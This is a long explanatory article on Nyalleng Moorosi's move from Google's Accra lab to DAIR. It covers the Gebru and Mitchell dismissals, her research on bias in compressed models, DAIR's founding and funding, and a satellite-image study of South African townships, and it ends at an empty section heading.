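# Nyalleng Moorosi's move from Google to the Distributed AI Research Institute

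## The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Nyalleng Moorosi, a computer scientist from Lesotho, was among the first employees of Google's AI laboratory in Accra, Ghana, and later worked with the company's Ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led that team together until Google ended their employment within three months of each other. Moorosi left Google after they did, though the order of events alone does not show that she left because of their departures. She then joined the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that Gebru launched in December 2021.

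### The Ethical AI team

The Ethical AI team had about a dozen members, who studied the social harms of AI systems. It was part of Google Brain, the most prominent of the company's AI laboratories. Google Brain belonged to Google Research, a division of more than 3,000 employees under Jeff Dean, who had built some of the technology behind Google's early search engine. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a research manager whom they came to regard as an ally, and Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president.

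The team began with Mitchell, who had come from Microsoft in 2016. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, two colleagues who wanted to make Google's products more ethical asked her in 2017 to manage them. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, had shown that commercial software for identifying gender from faces was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru had doubts about Google, but she told MIT Technology Review that the company was opening an office in Accra and she thought she could help with it.

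Research was the team's main job, though Mitchell also wanted it to shape products. Its best-known tool was the model card, a short document that describes when an algorithm works well and when it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted model cards. Gmail's suggested replies used to default to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, and Google removed gendered pronouns from the feature after a team member talked to an engineer about the problem. The team also helped persuade the company to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, at a time when Microsoft and Amazon were selling such services far more freely.

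In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to test whether a pedestrian's skin tone affected detection. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first, and months of meetings followed before the work could start. Gebru also said that public relations and policy staff had "watered down" results in earlier papers, so when the next dispute began, she expected it to be about wording.

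### The paper and the order to retract it

In September 2020 Gebru wrote to ask Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. These are AI systems that learn to predict words from enormous collections of text. Google already used its own model, BERT, in its search engine. Bender had written nothing on the subject, and the two decided to write a paper together. Five of its seven authors worked at Google: Gebru, Mitchell and three others from their team.

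The paper reported no new experiments. It was a survey, and the draft described in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) had 128 references and four main worries:

- Training the models takes a great deal of energy and money, so wealthy organisations reap most of the benefit while climate change falls hardest on marginalised communities. One earlier study had put the emissions of a single, unusually costly training method at 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide.
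- Text scraped from the web carries racist and sexist language, under-represents people with little internet access, and comes in quantities too large for anyone to audit.
- Money and talent spent on ever larger models are not available for other approaches, such as smaller and better curated datasets.
- Fluent machine-written text can fool people, because readers supply a meaning that the system never had.

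Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) named their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* after their description of a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They asked researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before building such models and to collect only as much data as they could document, but they did not ask anyone to stop building them.

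Google required internal review of every paper its researchers sent out. The authors submitted theirs for review on 7 October and received approval a day later, Vice reported. Dean also knew about the project that month. Gebru had mentioned it to him, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. On Thursday 19 November, Kacholia called Gebru into a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document's unnamed writers proposed no specific edits. They complained that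 the paper treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and said Google had engineered all its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems the paper described.

Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply in which she asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia answered on Monday 30 November, asking her to confirm that either the paper had been withdrawn or the names had been removed from it.

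On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the other to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference", described the handling of her paper as "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside.

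The next evening one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Gebru then found an email in her personal account in which Kacholia turned down the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," Kacholia wrote, adding that parts of the message to the mailing list were not what Google expected of a manager.

### Resignation or firing

Dean gave Google's version to staff on 3 December. He said that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that reviewers had found it below Google's bar because it left out newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that Gebru had set conditions for staying. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he wrote. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and she called the treatment of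 her paper censorship. "You can't even have your scientific voice," she said in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). She called what the company had done "resignating", meaning that it had accepted a resignation she had never offered.

Gebru and Google agree on much of what happened. The paper had approval when it went to the conference, but Dean and Kacholia decided against it afterwards. Gebru wrote that unless Google met her conditions, she would leave on a date she would work out with the company. Google refused the conditions and ended her employment at once.

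Kacholia's email supports Gebru's claim that Google fired her. Google chose the date and gave Gebru's conduct as a reason for the hurry, which is unusual for accepting a resignation. But Gebru had written that she might leave. Vice cited a California rule that counts it as a firing when an employer immediately dismisses a worker who has given notice with a leaving date. The rule fits Gebru's case only loosely, because she had offered to agree on a date but had not named one.

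Dean's complaints about the paper look weaker. Google employees who had organised the company's 2018 walkouts published figures showing that most internal reviews happened just before a deadline and 41 percent after it. They were campaigning for Gebru, but several researchers also told Bloomberg that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly. Dean also said the paper left out relevant research. The draft that MIT Technology Review saw mentioned work on reducing the cost and bias of language models, but argued that it fell short. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for their literature reviews. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, which is more or less what Gebru had asked to do.

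The walkout organisers also ran a public protest letter, which called the affair "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed it by 4 December, rising to more than 2,600 and 4,300 by 15 December. The Ethical AI team wrote separately to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on 16 December. Fortune (2020) reported that the team wanted Google to offer to rehire Gebru at a higher level, and wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise. The team also wrote that its research had to be able to contest the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

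### Mitchell's firing and the reorganisation

Mitchell stayed on as the team's leader and publicly criticised Google. In January 2021 the company locked her out of its network. *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) includes a statement that the company's systems had detected an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with outside accounts. Mitchell said she had used automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending old correspondence with Gebru on that subject to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses.

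Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, five weeks after the lockout by most accounts. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company cited multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her supporters hardly disputed that she had copied material, but they objected to the motive for punishing her. Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had said at the time of the lockout that it was "concerned" about retaliation for her activism and her support of Gebru. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can enforce a genuine security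 rule more strictly than usual against a critic. Deciding between them would require the files and evidence of how Google treated other employees who broke the same rules, and neither is public.

A day before the firing, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI that included the Ethical AI team and other groups. Croak reported to Dean. Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, according to a person familiar with the change (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). In Google's announcement (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*), Croak described a field full of conflict and hoped for conversation "in a more diplomatic way". Several members of the Ethical AI team learned of the reorganisation from the press, according to VentureBeat. Gebru called it "incredibly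 hurtful" that Croak was lending legitimacy to what Dean and his subordinates had done.

Dean closed the inquiry into Gebru's exit the day Google fired Mitchell. He apologised for a lack of sensitivity, but the company did not release the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). The company promised to tie vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, streamline the publication process and handle sensitive departures differently. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, had complained the day before of "zero accountability". A year later, Hanna announced a move from Google to DAIR in *On Racialized Tech Organizations and Complaint* (2022).

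### What Google could and could not control

The paper appeared at a conference on fairness in March 2021 despite Google's efforts to stop it, because Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major worked for a university and Gebru no longer worked for Google. Its fourth listed author was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". The other three Google authors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, were not listed, but Bender (2022) named them in a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Google's control extended to its employees' names and jobs. A study of pedestrians and skin tone had no outside authors who could release it independently, and in April 2021 Waymo had still not decided whether the researchers could publish their results.

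That control probably tightened afterwards, even if the review process also became clearer. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) presented the new process as more consistent and transparent. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams, and one of Dean's memos gave the legal department a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and deleting mentions of Google's own technology.

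The control also had consequences for Google. The fairness conference dropped the company as a sponsor, nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who works on AI's social effects, refused $60,000 in research money that Google had awarded him. Gebru wanted more independent research, outside oversight of technology companies, and legal protection for people who do ethics research inside them. She did not conclude that companies should do no ethics research.

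Google's reasons are much less clear. One employee who had experience with the review process said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, which supports the commercial explanation. Others suspected a turf war with responsible-AI groups that had closer ties to product teams. Gebru had also spent two years confronting managers over sexism and racism, and one Google researcher described her behaviour as "very far outside the norm". Google said that managers had held back their feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. Gebru doubted that the outcome was "just about this paper". Simonite could not establish who had decided against the paper, or why.

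## Moorosi's path from Google's Accra laboratory to DAIR

### Teaching, public research and Accra

Before Google recruited her, Moorosi taught at a university and then did research for the South African state. ZDNET's *AI for the world, or just the West?* (2025) calls the university "Forte", apparently a mistake for Fort Hare, one of the few that admitted Black South Africans under apartheid. Many of her students were poor, and she told the reporter it was "mind-boggling" to imagine completing her own degrees under that strain.

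She then became a senior researcher and data scientist at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's national research body, where she also led the data-science training programme, DSIDE. According to DSIDE's *Nyalleng Moorosi*, her projects there included predictive policing from social media data, ways of mining data without exposing private information, and Khulo, a system for tracking careers and modelling the job market. A later biography, CERN's *Moorosi, Nyalleng*, adds work on rhino poaching with the national parks service and on election sentiment with the public broadcaster.

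In 2018 Moorosi hired Raesetje Sefala at the CSIR, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024). Moorosi was therefore still at the CSIR for at least part of that year. Sefala had grown up in a township, one of the areas on the edges of South African cities to which apartheid confined Black residents. The two later studied townships with Gebru.

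Google dates the launch of its Accra laboratory to that same year. But Techpoint Africa's *How Google is driving artificial intelligence for Africa by Africans*, written about a year after Google announced its plans, treats the opening as recent news. Moorosi was one of the first employees, so she probably started in late 2018 or 2019. She said she joined because Google was building an office in Africa, where she wanted to be. "I wanted to go to Google Africa," she told ZDNET.

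Moustapha Cisse, a research scientist from Senegal, led the laboratory. Its staff came from ten countries and planned to work on health, farming, education and translation between African languages, and to design models small enough for the cheap phones that most people on the continent were buying. Moorosi, a software engineer at the laboratory, told Techpoint Africa that the more diverse the data behind an algorithm, the more accurately it would represent its users. By early 2020 she was working on fairness in AI and on satellite images of African cities, according to her speaker biography for AMLD, a machine-learning conference in Switzerland.

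She worked first with Google Brain and then with the Ethical AI team, according to a 2024 biography from DS-I Africa, a consortium for data science in health. The Ethical AI team was part of Google Brain, so she changed teams within the same laboratory. None of her biographies gives the date of this change, so it is unclear whether she was already working under Gebru and Mitchell when Google forced Gebru out in December 2020.

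### Her research on compressed models

Models that fit on a cheap phone are usually compressed versions of larger ones. Engineers can prune a neural network by deleting most of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or quantize it by storing each weight less precisely. Neither method changes overall accuracy much. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied who is most affected by the errors that compression adds. Moorosi and Sara Hooker contributed equally to the paper, and Samy Bengio, who managed Gebru and Mitchell, was another of its five authors. It dates from October 2020, the month Google's reviewers approved the stochastic parrots paper.

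The experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as hair colour, sex and youth. The researchers trained a standard image classifier to decide whether the person in a photograph was blond. They chose this task because the data were so unbalanced, with blond women making up 14 percent of the training images and blond men 0.85 percent. They then pruned the network at six levels, removing from 30 to 99 percent of its weights, and trained 30 models at each level to distinguish real effects from chance differences between training runs. They also tried two kinds of quantization.

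With 95 percent of the weights gone, accuracy fell only from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. The errors of men and women changed as follows (the third column applies the reported relative increases to the starting rates):

| Error | Before pruning | After 95% pruning | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| Women wrongly called blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.3% |
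| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8.4% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40.3% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves the overall score by sacrificing performance on rare groups. The first two rows fit that conclusion, although the men's rate started very low. The last two rows don't fit it well, because performance fell more for women than for men, though the original model already missed nearly two thirds of blond men and so had less room to get worse. Total errors rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes. The evidence on age is stronger. Errors rose by 36 percent for people not labelled young, against 21 percent for the young, and by 49 percent for older men.

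The paper also introduced a way to look for such damage when nobody has labelled the photographs by sex or age, which is usually the case. For every image, the method compares the majority prediction of the 30 uncompressed models with that of the 30 compressed ones. If the two differ, the image is a "compression identified exemplar", and a human expert should look at it. Pruning 90 percent of the weights produced 3,229 of these images, while quantization produced just over 400.

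A second version ranks every image by how much the labels from the uncompressed and compressed models differ. An image's score is $\sum_i |b_i - v_i|$, where $b_i$ is the number of uncompressed models that give it the label $i$ and $v_i$ is the number of compressed models that do. An auditor with limited time can start with the highest-scoring images.

Images with rare attributes appeared among the exemplars more often than their share of the training data would predict, which is what an auditor would want. The original model labeled only about half of the exemplars correctly, but this is partly a result of the method, because with only two possible labels, one group of models must be wrong whenever the original and compressed groups disagree. The test also used only one dataset and one rather trivial question about hair. Even so, a developer who checked only a compressed model's overall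 accuracy would have missed most of what the researchers found.

### When she left Google

Moorosi was apparently still at Google in September 2021. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, invited her to its first Sparks! forum, on the future of AI, and her biography for the event describes her as a Google engineer working on ethics and fairness. CERN's *Sparking the future of artificial intelligence* dates the forum and its public event to 17 and 18 September. In a podcast before the forum, CERN also introduced her as "Google's Nyalleng Moorosi", and she discussed ethics and corporate responsibility with the philosopher S. Matthew Liao. Organisers collect biographies in advance and don't always update them, so she could have left a little earlier. If the biography was current, she stayed at Google for more than nine months after Gebru left and almost seven after Mitchell did.

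Moorosi had moved to DAIR by 24 October 2023. On that day she gave an online talk for the University of Southern California about the undocumented decisions that go into machine-learning tools, and the notice for her *Beyond Datasets* (2023) lists her as a senior researcher at DAIR. DAIR launched in December 2021, so if she joined after the launch, she did so between then and October 2023.

Weaker evidence suggests that Moorosi was not at DAIR from the start. A poster for the township study by Mfupe, Klein and colleagues, *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, lists Gebru and Sefala under DAIR but Moorosi under "Google Research". The poster is undated, but it thanks DAIR for funding, and the paper of the same name went to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, so the poster probably dates from around DAIR's launch. Someone may have copied Moorosi's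 affiliation from an earlier draft.

The other clue is that DAIR's report on its first annual retreat and anniversary event, in December 2022, named Gebru, Hanna, Sefala and several other colleagues, but not Moorosi. The report was not a staff list, though, and she may have missed the trip or attended without giving a talk. It seems most likely that she moved in 2022 or 2023, but the evidence is too weak to tell which.

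### Her doubts about Google, and the resignations of Hanna and Baker

ZDNET's article contains the most direct account of why Moorosi's view of Google changed. Gebru, whom the reporter describes as a friend and colleague, contacted her to ask about the lack of African representation within Google Africa. Moorosi then began to question whether Google suited the kind of equity work she wanted to do. (Techpoint Africa had called the Accra team "extremely diverse" without saying how many of its members were African.) The ZDNET account is the reporter's paraphrase, and the reporter does not date the conversation or say that Moorosi left because of the dismissals.

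Without a date for Gebru's question, it is unclear whether Moorosi's doubts began before the dismissals. If Gebru asked it while both women worked at Google, the doubts came before either dismissal, and the dismissals can at most have added to them. If Gebru asked it later, Google had already forced her out, and that very likely influenced the conversation. "Colleague" fits either reading, since the two worked together again at DAIR.

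The reporter then writes that big technology companies "have appeared to censor" people who investigate the harms of technology, and that this is why Moorosi and Gebru wanted to put power in the hands of local communities. This passage is the closest the article comes to linking Moorosi with the events of 2020 and 2021, but it concerns the aims of their work and doesn't mention her resignation.

Moorosi apparently still worked at Google in September 2021, which suggests that she did not resign in immediate protest. Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022) mentions several colleagues who did, leaving the unit in February 2021 over Google's handling of the affair. But people often stay in a job for months after deciding to leave, and DAIR did not launch until December 2021.

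Alex Hanna's and Dylan Baker's moves are much better documented. Both announced on 2 February 2022 that they were leaving Google for DAIR. It was Hanna's last day, and she started as DAIR's director of research the next morning. Baker, who had been a software engineer at Google for four years, was to follow at the end of the month as an engineer and researcher. "I am quitting because I'm tired," Hanna wrote in a public essay, describing Google as a "white tech organization" that defended its ways of recruiting, ranking and making money. She also called Jeff Dean's defence of the publication process "laughable".

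Both told Bloomberg that the dismissals had weighed heavily on them and that they wanted to work with Gebru again. They also left because they thought Google had become less willing to listen to its employees, and pointed to its pursuit of Pentagon contracts despite staff objections. Google replied that it appreciated their contributions and was expanding its work on responsible AI.

Hanna and Baker were speaking for themselves, so their explanation may not apply to Moorosi, even though all three went from the same team to the same small institute. Moorosi also had ties to DAIR outside the Ethical AI team. She had hired Sefala years earlier, and Sefala became DAIR's first research fellow, according to Candid.Technology.

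### DAIR's founding, money and organisation

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she left Google. In its launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised "independent, community-rooted" research to counter the influence of large technology companies. DAIR calls research community-rooted when its questions and methods come from the communities it concerns, and its researchers live in or come from those communities.

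The staff are spread out for the same reason. Gebru objected to research that claims to serve a community but requires its members to move to Silicon Valley. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* quotes her as saying, "That's not the kind of thing I want to contribute to." Whatever else drew Moorosi to DAIR, this arrangement had an obvious practical advantage for her, since she lives in Lesotho and had joined Google in order to work in Africa.

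SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that DAIR began as a project of Code for Science and Society, a nonprofit that acts as the legal home for other people's initiatives, and planned to incorporate separately later. The nonprofit's announcement, *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*, named two advisers, Safiya Noble and Ciira wa Maina.

Reports of DAIR's starting budget differ. The Washington Post put it at $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. Tech Brew and SiliconANGLE gave the same total. The newsletter item *Corporate Ethics Counterbalance* gave $3 million and left out Rockefeller, as DAIR's own launch statement had.

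The funders' records settle part of this. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* shows a $1 million grant from October 2021, and the MacArthur Foundation lists another $1 million over two years. The Rockefeller Foundation announced its grant only in March 2022, and a copy of the release on Granted AI puts it at nearly $200,000, which explains less than a third of the gap. The Kapor and Open Society grants would have to add up to about $1.5 million for the $3.7 million total to be right, which is plausible given what Ford and MacArthur paid. The $3.7 million figure is the better one because it comes with the fuller list of funders, though the outlets that printed it may all have got it from the same place.

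Gebru said in Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* that most of the early grants came without restrictions on their use, but she still worried about depending on them. In December 2023 she wrote on DAIR's website that the institute would one day take a position that upset someone powerful in philanthropy and put everyone's job at risk, not just hers. She had hoped from the start to earn some income from consulting on AI ethics, and two years later she was still planning to test other sources of revenue.

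By then the team came from 14 countries on three continents. It had produced 15 publications in a year, including opinion pieces and book chapters as well as peer-reviewed papers. Several fellows also worked elsewhere or ran their own organisations. The Ford Foundation had just renewed its support with $1.1 million in funding until September 2025.

Moorosi was still at DAIR in late 2025. DAIR's *Nyalleng Moorosi* gives her title as research fellow and also calls her a senior researcher, working on models that "center populations often regarded as peripheral". *Nyalleng Moorosi*, an undated profile from the humanitarian organisation CDAC Network, also lists her as a DAIR fellow. In early 2024 she was co-advising Sefala, whom she had hired at the CSIR six years earlier. She is a founding member of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine-learning conference and network that began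 in 2017, and belongs to the A+ Alliance, a coalition against gender bias in AI.

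## Mapping South African townships from satellite images

Moorosi worked on one project at both Google and DAIR. It uses satellite images and machine learning to show where South Africa's townships are and how they have changed since apartheid. Sefala led the work, which began in 2018 as her master's project at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. In her CV, Sefala (2021) names Richard Klein, Moorosi and Gebru as her advisers. She also dates her placements at the CSIR to 2017 and the first weeks of 2018, so Moorosi may have hired her slightly earlier than MIT Technology Review reported.

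The NeurIPS conference published the paper by Sefala, Luzango Mfupe and colleagues in 2021, in a new track for datasets and benchmarks. Sefala is the first author. Mfupe, the third author, worked at the CSIR.

### What the census category hides

Spatial apartheid is the lasting separation of South African neighbourhoods by race and wealth, with unequal public services. Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, the state forced Black, Coloured and Indian people out of urban areas and into townships. The townships had small, uniform plots and received far less public money than the suburbs. South Africa repealed its apartheid laws in 1991, but many townships still lie beside gated suburbs with much better services.

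Statistics South Africa, which runs the census, divides the country into areas of 100 to 250 households and gives each area one of 11 land uses. Townships and suburbs share the label "formal residential". Suppose that a suburb has three clinics and a township of the same size has none. A table of clinics by land use would show an average of one and a half per formal residential area, which would hide the township's shortage. Officials use the census to allocate public spending, according to MIT Technology Review, so they may never see the gap. Sefala looked for data that showed townships over time and found none. Townships "don't seem to exist in official datasets anymore," she said in an interview for the Internet Health Report (2022).

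An analyst could still use census figures to find poor households, but the shared label prevents a simple check on whether the places that apartheid underfunded are still underfunded. The township project mapped neighbourhoods but not spending, so answering that question also requires combining the map with budgets or the locations of clinics.

### From satellite image to label

The South African National Space Agency supplied 6,768 images covering the country from 2006 to 2017. The researchers labelled the 550 images from 2011, the year of the census land-use map. Each is 21,688 pixels square. The paper gives the width of a pixel on the ground as 10 metres in the text and 2.5 metres in a caption. The caption must be right, because at 10 metres the 550 images would cover about 26 million square kilometres, more than 20 times the area of South Africa.

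The researchers then had to separate townships from suburbs among the 1,655 named places that the census classed as formal residential. Ten graduate students, who between them had grown up in all nine provinces, each checked the whole list and marked the townships, often after asking relatives. A place counted as a township if three students marked it, or if one student marked it and an outside source such as Wikipedia listed it as one. The most likely mistake was labeling a township as a suburb, since the students had to remember what places were like in 2011 and Wikipedia listed only 362 townships.

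Even with this correction, the land-use map made poor labels. A first model, trained on part of a set of 19 images, classified 61 percent of pixels correctly, but it had learned almost nothing. The researchers could tell from Cohen's kappa, a score that allows for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pixels the model gets right and $p_e$ is the share it would get right by chance. A kappa of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means it gets every pixel right. The model scored 0.0151, which implies that chance alone would have gotten about 60 percent of the pixels right. Farmland dominated the training data, and empty plots zoned for factories look much like other empty plots.

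The solution was to add a map of all 12.5 million buildings in the country in 2011, which the electricity company Eskom had made with the CSIR. A house in a township then got its label as follows:

1. The building map gives the house as a single point.
2. Software expands the point into a circle with a radius of 0.0007 degrees, or roughly 70 to 80 metres. The researchers found this distance by trial and error, looking for one that covered an average suburban house and yard.
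3. The software lays the circle over the corrected land-use map, finds that it falls in a township, and labels it accordingly.
4. Overlapping circles of the same type merge into one shape.
5. The software paints that shape onto a blank copy of the satellite image. Anything outside the shapes is background.

The circles are oversized, so the labels overstate how much land isolated buildings occupy. Eskom's staff mapped the buildings from images without visiting the sites, and in one rural sample 17 percent of the mapped buildings were false positives, compared with about 1 percent in towns.

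Some of the 12 resulting classes were impossible to tell apart from above, such as farmhouses and smallholdings. The researchers therefore combined them into four, using property prices as a guide:

| Final class | What it contains | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | Suburbs, smallholdings, farm buildings | 1.18% |
| Non-wealthy | Townships, informal settlements, villages, collective living quarters | 1.07% |
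| Non-residential | Commercial and industrial buildings, parks, buildings on vacant land | 0.14% |
| Background | Land without buildings | 97.61% |

These classes describe types of neighbourhood, not residents' incomes, so a labourer's cottage on a farm counts as wealthy and a rich family's house in a township doesn't. The final version also merges townships with villages and informal settlements. That is much less misleading than merging them with suburbs, but anyone studying townships alone needs the earlier, finer labels.

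The team did all this cheaply. The paper compares the work with a land-cover map of the Chesapeake Bay watershed in the United States, an area about a seventh the size of South Africa. That map took over ten months and cost $1.3 million. The comparison is a little unfair, since South African agencies had already made the land-use and building maps.

### How accurate the model was

The main model was a U-Net, a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel. It shrinks an image to capture each pixel's surroundings, then enlarges it to recover the outlines. The researchers fed it tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each covering an area about 640 metres across. Much smaller and much larger tiles worked badly.

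Adding the buildings raised accuracy on the 12 classes to 92.94 percent and kappa to 0.6299. With four classes, the figures were 96.14 percent and 0.7578. Kappa is the better guide, because a program that marked the entire country as background would label 97.6 percent of pixels correctly. To keep the model from labeling everything as background, the researchers removed training tiles with 30 percent or more background. In the later experiments, they also weighted errors on each class by $1/\log(1.02 + N_c/N)$, where $N_c/N$ is the class's share of pixels. With the shares in the table, a mistake on a non-residential pixel would count about 33 times as much as one on a background pixel.

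For a larger test they used 100 satellite images, 60 for training, 20 for tuning and 20 for testing, and compared the U-Net with another network, DeepLabV3+. The paper reports precision of about 90 percent or more for every class except non-residential, where the U-Net scored 81 percent. These figures probably overstate the performance of both networks. A predicted neighbourhood had to overlap the labelled one by a minimum amount to count as correct. Raising that minimum should lower the score, but in the paper the score rises to over 99 percent at the strictest setting, which suggests that the calculation dropped bad matches instead of counting them as errors.

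The poster by Mfupe and colleagues reports a stricter measure, which divides the area where prediction and label overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the result across classes. The U-Net scored 66 percent on four classes and 46 percent on 12. The best result the researchers knew of on a similar task with ten classes was 55 percent.

They also tested the model on each of the nine provinces after training it on the other eight. The U-Net's accuracy ranged from 81 to 86 percent, with an average kappa of 0.77, so what it learned in one part of the country was useful in another. Non-residential areas were again the main weakness. In Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, the model recognised only 58 percent of them and usually mistook the rest for wealthy neighbourhoods or background. Villages and informal settlements can also be hard to identify because they are small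 and irregular. Early versions misclassified the township where Sefala grew up, and she used her knowledge of it to correct them, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported.

### A new neighbourhood beside a mall

In one example from the paper, the researchers used the model to look for change near a large shopping mall in Gauteng. The land was open in 2011 and labelled as background, but by 2017 it had houses. The researchers reduced the sharper 2017 image to the 2011 resolution and ran the model, which classified the new houses as a wealthy neighbourhood. They then subtracted the old labels from the new ones. Each class had its own shade of grey, so each kind of change produced a different number, such as 131 for background to wealthy. They blurred the result to remove specks and recorded the location and size of each changed patch.

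They estimated that about 90 percent of vacant land in Gauteng had stayed vacant. Of the land that developers had built on, about 60 percent had become wealthy neighbourhoods and 30 percent non-wealthy ones. The paper cites a study by Samy Katumba and David Everatt, which also found that wealthy housing dominated construction in the province.

But in the same calculation, only about 45 percent of wealthy pixels were still wealthy six years later. Suburbs don't disappear that fast, so error must account for much of the apparent change. Mistaking shops for wealthy housing could also inflate the 60 percent figure, especially around malls. The researchers had no 2017 labels to check any of this against, and they called the results preliminary.

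### Geography or machine learning?

In *AI for the world, or just the West?*, Moorosi described the trouble they had publishing the study. Reviewers from mostly white, Western institutions called it geography, she said, although it used the same algorithms and metrics as other machine-learning research. Many papers at the time relied on toy datasets. "We had this dataset about actual things, and it was too niche," she told ZDNET. She replied that segregated planning shaped cities in many former British colonies, such as Nairobi and Lagos. She thought the subject seemed niche only to people who had not experienced what colonisation did to African cities.

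The paper was published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which is good evidence that it counts as machine learning research. But it was accepted through a track that had not existed a year earlier. When NeurIPS announced the track, the organisers admitted that the conference had been accepting fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, partly because its reviewing guidelines suited papers about algorithms. The new track accepted 174 of 484 submissions in its first year (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*).

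So a dataset of American suburbs would also have been hard to publish under the old rules. After Gebru said that such work was "very difficult to publish", an interviewer for Communications of the ACM gave much the same explanation, that one of Sefala's biggest innovations was a way to build a dataset, not an algorithm. The same problem weakens Moorosi's comparison with toy datasets, because reviewers tolerate toy data when a paper's contribution is a new algorithm.

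That doesn't fully explain the word "niche". A leading computer-vision conference had published a paper in 2019 that used the Chesapeake Bay map, and a single American watershed is hardly a broader subject than a whole country, though that paper also proposed a new method. ZDNET's article doesn't name the conferences or journals that rejected the township study, so their decisions on similar papers can't be compared. Most likely, the rejections were due in large part to the bias against datasets, and indifference to Africa contributed. The field wasn't uniformly hostile, however. Sefala's CV lists talks at two NeurIPS workshops in 2018, with an award at one of them, and a keynote at a computer-vision workshop in 2019.

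Moorosi's point about former colonies is a persuasive defence of the research question, but it applies less well to the trained model, which the researchers tested only within South Africa. They rejected American datasets because American neighbourhoods look too different, and a study of Nairobi would probably need its own labels for the same reason.

### Who has used the data

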